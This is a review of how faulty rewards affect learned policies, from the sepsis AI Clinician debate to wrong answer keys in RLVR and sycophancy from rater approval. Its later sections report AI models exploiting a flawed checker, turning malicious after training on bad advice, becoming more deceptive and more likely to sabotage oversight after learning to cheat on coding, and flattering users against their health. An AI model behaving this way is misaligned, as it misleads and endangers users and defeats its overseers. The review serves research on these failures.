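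The final policy chose the largest fluid volumes for patients in shock more often than doctors did, but the highest vasopressor doses less often. Some states remained mixed. The learned values were lower for 69.9% of the doctors' choices than for the policy's recommendations, with 99% confidence. Liu and colleagues calculated this confidence by relearning the values 100 times from random resamples of the patients, which measures only the effect of chance. They note that resampling cannot detect bias in the data, because every resample has the same bias. In the severity example, a similar calculation with enough patients would give very high confidence that the treatment kills.

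### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented the policy at the centre of this debate. They divided patients' conditions into 750 states and used hospital records to estimate how each of the 25 dose combinations moved patients between states. According to Riachi and colleagues, Komorowski's team learned a policy for each of 500 clusterings and kept the one with the highest worst-case estimate of its value.

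Komorowski and colleagues reported that the estimated value of the AI Clinician's treatment was on average reliably higher than that of the doctors' treatment. In a large separate group of patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses had matched the AI Clinician's. The second finding could be due to confounding, since the patients whose doses matched may have been easier to treat.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) objected that a policy of giving no drugs also scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 runs. They suspected a fault in the model or the scoring method. Nearly two-thirds of the patients had never received vasopressors, so the model mostly reflected healthier patients, for whom doing nothing was often right.

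*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply from the AI Clinician's developers, explains that the scoring method discards every patient whose treatment differs from the policy under test. For the no-drug policy, this leaves only patients who received no drugs, and they are the healthiest. The paper argues that the AI Clinician's own score does not have this fault, because the system recommended higher vasopressor doses on average than doctors gave, and less fluid. If the data had simply rewarded inaction, it would mostly have recommended neither treatment.

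This is a good reply to the criticism that the AI Clinician had only learned to do nothing, but it does not rule out confounding in particular states or in the advice to give less fluid. The doctors may have given more fluid to the patients most likely to die.

Jeter and colleagues also tried to rebuild the system. They used data from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, and shortened the time steps to one hour. About 40% of these patients died, and the estimated value of the best learned policy corresponded to a mortality of about 30%. But for one patient whose course they plotted, the policy recommended no treatment for much of a 15-hour period in which blood pressure was below the recommended minimum of 65 mm Hg.

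In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues pointed out that this was a different model trained on a small and unusual group of patients. Jeter's group had included only patients who received both treatments, which removed some of the hardest decisions, those about whether to start treatment at all. Komorowski and colleagues also questioned the choice of patient. The doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors, probably for reasons outside the data. That objection is fair, but it also shows how easily a hidden cause can affect the decisions in the records.

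To defend their model of patients, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million courses of treatment under the doctors' own policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data, and the simulated stays were almost the right length. But a confounded model can also pass this test. In the severity example, a model that ignores severity predicts 36.5% deaths for the treated half and 15% for the untreated half, an average of 25.75%, which is exactly the share that died. The model goes wrong only when someone uses it to predict what would happen if doctors changed their choices.

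The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted to add short-term rewards for restoring blood pressure, because fluids and vasopressors act on it directly. Komorowski and colleagues answered that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and that treatment aimed at improving measurements can harm patients in the long run. They therefore preferred to reward survival at 90 days.

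Liu and colleagues tested a compromise in which the algorithm also received a reward when a patient's predicted risk of death fell. The algorithm then rated 64.0% of doctors' choices as inferior, down from 69.9%, and its average recommended fluid volume fell from 485 to 419 ml per step. Its advice was closer to what doctors do, but not necessarily better.

Results from the second group of patients raised further doubts. Jeter and colleagues noted that giving up to 1.2 litres less fluid than the AI Clinician advised seemed to have no effect on mortality in this group, but nearly doubled it in the original database. Komorowski and colleagues attributed part of the difference to noise, since the original test set had 3,417 patients and the second group had 80,257. They also acknowledged that the comparison averages the dose difference over a whole stay, so a patient who gets a litre more than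 advised and later a litre less counts as a perfect match.

Neither side established whether the AI Clinician's advice would save lives. Jeter's strongest example comes from a different model, and the original model's fit to the data is little evidence of what would happen if treatment changed. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the system was not ready for clinical use and might have learned some wrong decisions.

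### What happens inside a four-hour step

Jeter and colleagues also criticised the four-hour steps. Vasopressors raise blood pressure almost at once, so a patient's pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor starts the drug, all within one step. The average pressure for that step may be normal. The record then shows a vasopressor given to a patient with normal blood pressure, and an algorithm could learn to recommend that. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours is "quite coarse" and described it as a compromise between following rapid changes and having enough data.

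A common remedy is to pair each action with the readings from the previous step, so that no reading taken after the drug can count as a reason for giving it. But this can make cause and effect appear reversed. Suppose a patient's glucose is normal from 04:00 to 08:00 and spikes at 09:10, and at 09:20 a nurse raises the insulin rate. The processed record shows normal glucose, then more insulin, then high glucose, as if the insulin had caused the spike. In sepsis, a vasopressor given in response to a collapse could appear to have caused it.

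*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found that processing real intensive-care records into fixed time steps often reversed the apparent order of a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it. When both fell in the same step, this happened more than 70% of the time. The problem was already common with one-hour steps and grew with longer ones. Averaging also hid episodes of dangerously high or low glucose. Of the 50 papers on reinforcement learning from medical records that the study reviewed, 43 used data processed into fixed steps.

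The same study trained policies on simulated records of 30 virtual diabetes patients and tested them on the simulator. With four-hour steps, every policy did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions had produced the records, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the unprocessed data. The usual evaluation on the processed records predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. The effect in sepsis may be smaller, because doctors tend to act when a patient gets worse, whereas the simulated clinician made decisions at random times, and because the simulator provides fewer other measurements that could make up for the lost detail.

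*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 patient stays. Policies learned with one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall and were the most stable, provided that the researchers used the same estimate of the doctors' behaviour throughout. With data in two-hour steps, the two-hour policy scored 95.2 out of 100, the four-hour policy 91.4 and the doctors 94.1, but the uncertainty ranges of the two learned policies overlapped. With data in four-hour steps, the one-, two- and four-hour policies all scored about 94.9. The study estimated these scores from past records and paired each state with the next step's action, so reversed cause and effect could have distorted both the policies and their scores.

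Shorter steps, however, give the policy more chances to move into situations its data doesn't cover, because a two-hour infusion becomes twelve separate ten-minute decisions. In the diabetes simulation, ten-minute steps gave better results than two-hour steps but worse results than the original irregular timing. The study recommends keeping the real intervals between decisions and using an algorithm that accounts for their length.

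### Keeping the policy close to what doctors did

Most methods for learning from stored records now use some form of pessimism, which means that they favour actions with good evidence behind them. The simplest version removes rare actions from the menu. The AI Clinician could recommend only doses that doctors had given relatively often in the same state, and the time-step study removed any dose whose estimated probability under the doctors' policy was below a threshold. A softer version subtracts a penalty that grows as the number of records shrinks:

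score = estimated value − k × standard error

In the earlier ten-dose example, the tenth dose, which is bad and rarely given, has the highest estimate about 26% of the time. If k is 2, it has the highest score less than 1% of the time. Pessimism also prevents the advice to leave the sickest patients untreated, because an action with no records either gets a very large penalty or is excluded from the choices.

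A pessimistic algorithm gives the same penalty to a good treatment that is rare in the records. Suppose the tenth dose is the best, with a true value of +0.5 against 0 for the other nine. An algorithm that picks the highest estimate would choose it about 64% of the time, and the pessimistic one only about 7%. The pessimistic algorithm would need roughly 13 times as many records of that dose to have an even chance of choosing it. Liu and colleagues point out that their policy can't recommend vasopressors in states where doctors never gave them, so it could not reveal a benefit there.

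A limit on each decision doesn't guarantee that anyone has tried the whole course of treatment. Suppose that at three decisions in a row, a policy picks a dose that doctors chose 5% of the time. If the doctors' choices were independent, only one patient in 8,000 would have received that sequence, or about two in a dataset the size of Gottesman's. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues reported that doctors had given the AI Clinician's recommended dose more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, nearly a third, doctors had given it 5% of the time or less. The policies in the time-step study also had very different dosing patterns from the doctors', despite the threshold.

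Pessimism does not correct for confounding. In the severity example, there are 100 records with treatment and 100 without, so both options are common enough to pass any reasonable threshold. Subtracting two standard errors lowers the survival rate to about 54% with treatment and 78% without, so the algorithm still recommends no treatment.

### When wrong rewards still give a good policy

Pessimism can have such a strong effect that the reward hardly matters. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) used stored data with deliberately wrong rewards to train a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward. They set every reward to zero, replaced the rewards with random numbers, or reversed their sign so that good hopping earned a penalty. Many of the resulting policies moved better than the policy that had produced the data, and some beat policies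 trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright for longer. The accompanying web page, *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, reports that the researchers trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms on 30 datasets. Most of the datasets showed the effect to some degree.

The "survival" in the title refers to staying within the recorded data, which here also keeps the robot on its feet. Each recording stopped when the robot was about to fall, so the data contain nothing about what happens afterwards, and a pessimistic algorithm assumes the lowest possible reward from then on. Suppose that rewards range from −1 to 1, a trial lasts 100 steps, and the reversed reward is −0.5 for every step upright. A robot that falls after 20 steps gets −10 for those steps and an assumed −1 for each of the other 80, a total of −90. A robot that stays up gets −50, so staying up scores higher even though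 every upright step is penalized. If the algorithm assumed a reward of zero after the fall, falling early would score higher.

Copying the recorded actions does not have the same effect. In a small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid, a policy that imitated the data failed, while a pessimistic policy reached the key with each of the wrong rewards. Recordings ended early if the agent touched the lava, so the pessimistic algorithm favoured routes that led to long recordings, and the longest recordings ended at the key.

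Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately finds the policy with the highest observed reward among those that stay within the data in the long run. A wrong reward is therefore harmless if every policy the algorithm might select from that group is nearly as good as the best policy under the true reward. This holds, for example, if an optimal policy produced the data, or if recordings last longer the better the robot performs. The proof also requires the data to include every situation the best policy would encounter and every action it would take. To guarantee safety alone, it is enough that all the recorded situations are safe and the policy stays among them, whatever the reward.

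The effect was weak in datasets where the length of a recording had little relation to performance. More varied data can also weaken it. Such data improves the best policy an algorithm can learn from the true reward, but it also lets the algorithm learn more bad policies from a wrong reward.

Li and colleagues mention healthcare as a field where skilled people make the decisions and step in to prevent disasters, which could give the data a helpful bias. But sepsis records don't clearly meet the conditions. They include thousands of deaths, so patients can die even under a policy that stays within the data. Longer records don't indicate better care either. In the time-step study, patients who died spent an average of 61 hours in intensive care, compared with 46 for survivors. If an import error swapped deaths and survivals, a policy limited to recorded doses would choose the deadliest of them.

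The bias in the data can also work against the user, and Li and colleagues warn that even a correct reward may then not lead to the right behaviour. If every doctor in a hospital gives too much fluid, a policy that stays within that hospital's records will give too much as well.

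## What wrong answer keys do to language models

Unlike a dosing system that learns from old records, a language model in RLVR can try new answers throughout training. The weak point is the answer key, because an error there can lead training to reward a wrong answer. The damage depends largely on whether the model ever gives that answer.

### How GRPO turns marks into an update

The most popular algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, often 8 or 16, and the program marks each answer 1 or 0. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer:

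advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

GRPO is a policy gradient method, so a positive advantage makes the tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose a model must calculate the infusion rate for an 80 kg patient who needs 0.1 micrograms of a vasopressor per kilogram per minute, from a syringe with 80 micrograms per millilitre. The right answer is 6 ml per hour. Of the model's eight answers, three are 6, two are 0.1 because the model didn't convert minutes to hours, and three are other wrong numbers. With the right answer key, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = 1.29. The table compares this with two wrong keys.

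| Answer (ml per hour) | Number of answers | Advantage if the key says 6 | Advantage if the key says 0.1 | Advantage if the key says 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (right) | 3 | +1.29 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | −0.77 | +1.73 | 0 |
| Other wrong numbers | 3 | −0.77 | −0.58 | 0 |

If the key lists 0.1, the correct answers get a negative advantage and the model learns to skip the conversion. Only two answers match this key, and GRPO gives rarer successes a larger advantage, so it reinforces each of them more strongly than it would a rewarded answer under the correct key. If the key lists 600, no answer matches, all eight rewards are 0, and the question has no effect on the model.

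In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong key active if the model sometimes gives that answer and inactive if it never does. Inactive keys never cause a wrong answer to be rewarded, but training on those problems is wasted. After training on a set of 800 problems, a small model averaged 44.5% on six mathematics benchmarks when a tenth of the keys were inactive and 36.1% when half were.

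### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

Some experiments seemed to show that the accuracy of the answer key hardly matters. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, with several kinds of faulty reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Training with correct keys raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, while rewards decided by a coin flip raised it by 21.4. The researchers also took the model's most common answer to each training question, kept only the questions where that answer was wrong, and used those wrong answers as the key. Training on this key raised the score by 24.1 points.

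Other models, such as Llama and OLMo, mostly gained little from the same rewards or got worse. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions are newer than the model's training data. Every reward other than the correct answer key changed its score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

The gain from coin-flip rewards is surprising because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so random rewards have an average advantage of zero and their updates should cancel out. Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping, a feature of GRPO that keeps updates small. Clipping sets limits about 20% above and below the probability a token had when the model wrote the answers. Past a limit, it blocks updates that would push the probability further out but allows those that push it back.

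A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping pulls it back from both sides and random rewards leave its probability roughly unchanged. A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits at 0.68 and 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, only the lower limit takes effect, and it always pushes the token's probability up. Random rewards therefore make the model's most likely tokens even more likely.

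One of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's likely behaviours, writing Python code, was useful. Before training with faulty rewards, the model wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those answers but only 28.0% of the rest. After the training, it wrote code in about 90% of its answers or more. Telling the model before this training to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, while the same instruction lowered one Llama model's score by 21.6 points. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, coin-flip rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, and scores rose or fell by chance from run to run.

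Clipping doesn't explain the gain from incorrect keys, since those rewards aren't random. Shao and colleagues guess that many wrong answers are close to the right one, so the reasoning that leads to them is mostly sound. They also guess that training on a wrong key still teaches the model to put its answer in a form the checker can read. A reward for format alone, which accepted any answer in the required box, raised the score by 13.8 points.

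### Leaked questions and low starting scores

The rival explanation is benchmark leakage. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen reproduced none and answered 2% correctly.

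Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, each with five or ten steps. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that faulty rewards had only helped Qwen recall memorised answers.

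The evidence of leakage is strong, but the arithmetic test doesn't prove that leakage caused the whole gain. Wu and colleagues also use clipping to explain how random rewards bring out memorised answers, because a model gives memorised text a high probability. By this reasoning, random rewards should help wherever the model is already confident, whether it has seen the question or has a reliable method. On the ten-step problems, its typical token had a probability of about 0.5, and clipping has little net effect at that level, whatever the reason for the uncertainty. The arithmetic training also used a different reward, which gave partial credit for answers close to the right number.

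Later work has not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers of the Qwen model that switch it to memorised answers. But it treats any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what it sets out to show. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's answers are. It reports that its training sets don't overlap with those listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but Wu and colleagues found leakage in the test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes another explanation, in which clipping is too weak to matter and strong models gain regardless of family.

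Part of the gain may also come from measuring the model badly before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat better prompting before researchers claim it improved reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model did much better without the standard chat format, and that most of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to that level. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's group, an irrelevant prompt raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4% without any training, close to the gain from coin-flip rewards.

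The first version of *Spurious Rewards* suggested that RLVR was bringing out useful reasoning learned earlier. In their February 2026 revision of the abstract, Shao and colleagues more cautiously state that large gains from random rewards need not reflect a real improvement in ability. The conference version recommends that researchers use such rewards as a control. If a new training method does no better than random rewards, its gain is weak evidence that the method itself works.

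### Training on answers that really are wrong

Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers that Shao's group had used and found that 8 were right. To clean the full set, they had GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, list every valid answer to each problem. A symbolic checker then compared each supposedly wrong answer with the list, and GPT-5 judged the cases where the checker found no match. The researchers inspected 100 of these judgements by hand, added the errors they found to GPT-5's instructions, and repeated the process. The final 100 contained no errors, which puts GPT-5's error rate on these cases below about 3% with 95% confidence.

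The procedure removed 16.4% of the set and left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. GPT-5 Pro could have removed some problems by mistake, but that would only make the set smaller. A model trained on the remaining problems scored lower than one trained on correct keys, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition. Averaged over five benchmarks, the loss grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

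With one attempt at each problem, the model still did better than before training. But it did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, so it seems to have learned nothing useful from the wrong keys beyond the format. With several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. Zhu and Kang attribute this to a loop in which the model earns rewards for mistakes it already tends to make. During training, its average reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the correct ones, and its answers became shorter and less varied.

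Random keys were much worse. When the key to each problem was a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained score, although Zhu and Kang stopped this training early. Most questions would have no effect, because no answer would match the key. But Zhu and Kang used groups of 16 answers, and when only one answer in a group matches, its advantage is 3.87. A few wrong answers that matched by chance would therefore be reinforced very strongly, which may explain the drop in score.

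A random key always rewards the same wrong number, whereas the coin flips in Shao's experiment may reward an answer once and penalise it the next time. Zhu and Kang's criticism therefore undermines the claim that incorrect keys work nearly as well as correct ones, but it doesn't explain the gain from coin flips, which involve no keys.

Zhu and Kang also tested five variants of GRPO, some of which other researchers had proposed as remedies for noise. With half the keys wrong, all five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct keys, and none was consistently better than ordinary GRPO with the same wrong keys. One variant corrects the update for a known error rate, but it failed even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true rate. Like the reward correction of Wang, Liu and Li described earlier, it relies on errors being equally likely on every question. Here, particular questions had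 wrong keys, and the formula doesn't identify which ones.

Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made, using BIRD, a data set for training models to translate questions into database queries. They drew 600 items at random from its training set. One researcher proposed corrections, another checked them, and a third resolved disagreements. They changed 372 items, or 62%. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, separately on the original and corrected items. On a test set that other people had already corrected, the models trained on the original items were 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points less accurate. This is better evidence about ordinary practice than the mathematics experiments, because nobody introduced the errors on purpose and the models were much larger. The same correction formula again gave no consistent improvement.

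### Errors that training can absorb

Soon afterwards, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reported much smaller losses from a different kind of error in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained models on 374 short Python exercises, each with three tests, and reversed all the test results for a random share of the groups. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score was within one point of the score from training with correct results. A larger loss is possible, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. At 40% and above, scores fell substantially.

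The formula for the advantage shows why the models still learned despite the reversed marks. Reversing all eight marks in the infusion example changes the sign of each advantage but not its size. Plesner and colleagues chose the reversed groups afresh each time a question came up, so if 20% of groups are reversed, a question has four updates in the right direction for each one in the wrong direction, and the average update is 60% of its normal size. But a wrong key in a data set is wrong every time the question comes up, so repetition makes the damage worse.

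Reversing the marks of individual answers did more harm. When 10% of answers had their marks reversed, one model's best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, though only two runs support the lower figure. Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong. Reversing all the marks changes them all to 1, so the update is still zero. Reversing only one mark makes that wrong answer the group's only success and gives it an advantage of 2.65, about twice that of a right answer in the infusion example.

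*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reversed the marks of individual answers in a larger programming task, also with groups of eight. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the speed of learning is proportional to 1 − a − b, the same factor by which flipped results shrink the difference between two treatments. When this factor is zero, the model learns nothing, and when it is negative, the model gets worse. Accepting wrong programs did more damage than rejecting right ones. At a factor of 0.3, the model solved 14.6% of problems if most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0% if most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8% when all marks were correct.

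Gupta and Joshi use this distinction to reconcile the two sides. The studies that found noise tolerable mostly used random flips, while Zhu and Kang used wrong keys that matched the model's own mistakes. The review's main conclusion is that the structure of the errors matters more than their number, and the worst errors are those a model can learn to trigger. In one experiment, a checker on an arithmetic task accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and the share of problems it solved fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the checker made the same error only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

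A faulty test that the model can't exploit may do little harm. In another study in the review, weak tests for Python exercises accepted some wrong programs. This raised the reward during training by about 8 points but did not change accuracy on other problems.

Yang and colleagues propose repairing keys during training. Their method replaces a key with the model's most common answer if that answer has been the most common for some time and its share is growing. With half the keys inactive, the method raised the average score from 36.1% to 44.9%. In the infusion example, it could replace a key of 600 with 6, the most common of the eight answers. But their proof assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one in the key. This assumption doesn't hold for Zhu and Kang's set, where the wrong keys came from the model's most common answers, so the method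 would tend to leave those keys in place.

Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, and most of the tasks were mathematical. MATH-500 leaked into Qwen's training data, which casts doubt on all results from testing Qwen on MATH-500, including some that support the case against noise. Zhu and Kang partly avoid this problem by also testing on competitions held after the model's last update, and by using other models and a corrected test for the database queries.

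### How often keys and checkers are wrong

BIRD's 62% error rate is high, but other audits have also found many errors. Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for several datasets. Reference solutions are wrong for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, which marks individual steps of mathematical reasoning. Checkers also reject correct answers. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and the checker had usually rejected them because of their language, format or notation. Four common configurations of mathematics checkers accepted 53.8% to 95.2% of answers that were equivalent to the key but written differently.

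Checkers for code more often make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of real software faults for models to repair. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled in an audit, a program that searched for weaknesses found an incorrect repair that passed all the tests. Because this figure describes a benchmark, it is relevant to how far to trust published scores but doesn't directly show what models learned. It is also the share of tasks for which a wrong repair can pass, not the share of passing repairs that are wrong.

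These rates cannot simply be converted into lost accuracy. In the infusion example, an audit would count a key of 600 and a key of 0.1 as one error each, but only the key of 0.1 would teach the model a wrong method. Auditors therefore cannot tell harmful errors from harmless ones unless they also check how often the model gives the wrong answer in the key.

### When the reward favours bad advice

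The studies so far measure only accuracy. Nobody checked whether a model that scored nine points lower on competition mathematics also gave dangerous advice or became willing to hurt people. Gupta and Joshi mention one experiment in which noisy rewards reduced a model's score on a general science test from 73.9% to 43.9%. The damage extended beyond the training task, but it was still a loss of ability.

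Other research does look at harmful behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. An OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), tested whether reinforcement learning could cause it too.

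Researchers trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, on questions about health, law, car maintenance and programming. A second language model graded the answers, with instructions to reward accurate answers in some runs and inaccurate ones in others. The researchers then asked the trained models 44 unrelated questions, such as what the models would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

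The models rewarded for inaccurate answers gave more such replies as training went on. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini that had never had safety training. Some models also took on another persona in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy". The models became less coherent later in training, so the researchers used the last version of each model that still gave mostly coherent answers.

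In earlier experiments, models learned to copy bad answers written by another model, so they might have learned malice from the text. In these runs, o3-mini wrote its own answers and received only a score for each. Wang and colleagues conclude that the broader misbehaviour is easy to trigger, perhaps because the model already contains some representation of it.

They looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into separate patterns called features. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after training on bad advice and picked out those that had become more active. One, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it in the badly trained models reduced their misbehaviour. This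 supports the idea that the feature helps cause the misbehaviour.

Their explanation resembles the clipping account of random rewards, since in both cases training strengthens something the model already has. A model has read many texts by or about people who give reckless advice. If the grader rewards reckless medical advice, the model can easily score well by imitating such a person, but it also takes on that person's other bad habits.

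To test how much bad data it takes to cause misbehaviour, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of wrong answers. With subtly wrong health advice, mild misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the examples were wrong. With insecure code, it took 75%. The toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the 44 questions still showed no misbehaviour at that level. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy the answers it is given, so the thresholds may not apply to reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues also warn that 25% isn't a safe limit, because deliberately chosen data can have an effect in much smaller amounts.

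The damage was easy to reverse, at least in this case. After a model was trained on insecure code, further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misbehaviour to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, even though the insecure code had nothing to do with health.

Other groups have since found similar features. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, examined four models with public weights. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting the features brought misaligned models back to almost normal behaviour. They also searched a million web documents for the features' likely origin and found many stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified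 the relevant patterns in a model before any harmful training and compared them with random patterns of the same size. Finding the patterns this early is stronger evidence that the persona comes first than finding them only after a model has started to misbehave.

The early signal is less proven as a practical warning. Wang and colleagues knew what misbehaviour to look for, could measure it easily, and compared models before and after a short period of training. Even without the 44 questions, they found the important features among those that changed most, but they needed the questions to show which features affected behaviour. A developer who didn't know what had gone wrong after months of mixed training would have a harder task.

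It is also unclear whether ordinary errors in answer keys have this effect. In the supervised experiments, wrong answers to mathematics questions caused about as much misbehaviour as wrong advice on health or law, but a model had been instructed to write those wrong answers. A mistaken key in RLVR rewards only a final number, which the model may reach through an unintentional error such as a missed unit conversion. The closest test in the OpenAI study used models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. These models gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but they were more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and their toxic persona feature was more active.

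## Approval as a reward, and whose approval it is

Developers often use people's approval as the reward for advice on questions that have no answer key, such as whether to leave a job or confront a relative. Approval can be a faulty reward because of how people judge or who is judging.

### From comparisons to a score

The reward models used in RLHF usually link raters' choices to scores through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

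chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. Suppose a man writes that he feels well and wants to stop taking his blood pressure tablets. Response A agrees with him, and response B tells him to keep taking them until he has seen his doctor. If 60% of raters prefer A, the formula puts A's score ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 above B's. The reward model might give the responses 0.41 and 0, or 5.41 and 5, since only the gap matters. The gap depends on the share of raters who chose A, and does not measure how much stopping the tablets could harm the man.

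A thumbs-up rates one response without comparing it to another, so the developer trains a model to predict how likely a user is to click the button and uses that prediction as the reward. Clicks are free to collect but rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart, or "Love" reaction, to about 0.1% of its messages.

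### Careless, mistaken and unrepresentative raters

Some raters hardly read the responses or click the wrong one. If a fifth of all choices flip at random, the 60% preference for A becomes 56% and the gap in scores falls from 0.41 to 0.24. A still ranks first, but random flips shrink large gaps much more than small ones, which can change the result when there are more than two responses.

Suppose the model has ten ways to agree with the man and one way to correct him. Nine of the agreeing responses beat the correction 60% of the time. The tenth tells him to throw his tablets away and wins only 1% of the time. With accurate ratings, the agreeing responses score 0.09 below the correction on average, because raters almost always reject the tenth. If a fifth of the raters' choices are flipped, the agreeing responses score 0.08 above the correction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in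 *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that light training makes agreement more common whenever agreeing responses have the higher average score. Careless rating would therefore be enough to make this model agree more often, if it starts out giving the ten agreeing responses equally often.

Other raters read carefully and sincerely prefer the worse answer. They may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. More raters of the same kind would not help, because this is a systematic reward error. Training also magnifies it. With two possible responses, Shapira and colleagues' analysis gives:

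new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × gap in scores)

β measures how strongly training pursues the reward. If the model agrees with the man 30% of the time before training and the gap is 0.41, it agrees 39% of the time when β is 1, 76% when β is 5 and 96% when β is 10. A modest majority of raters can thus produce a model that almost always agrees. A model that rarely agreed to begin with is better protected. Starting from 1%, it would reach only 7% when β is 5.

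Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreeing with a user above correcting them. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, so correction scored higher on most. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on the prompts where it had the higher average, and rarer on the others. Because the model was told which kind of response to write, its spontaneous answers might score differently.

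They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. In the tablet example with two responses, a penalty of 0.41 cancels the gap and keeps agreement at 30%. They prove that the penalty prevents agreement from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they did not test it in training. It also requires a detector that can identify false beliefs and recognise responses that endorse them indirectly.

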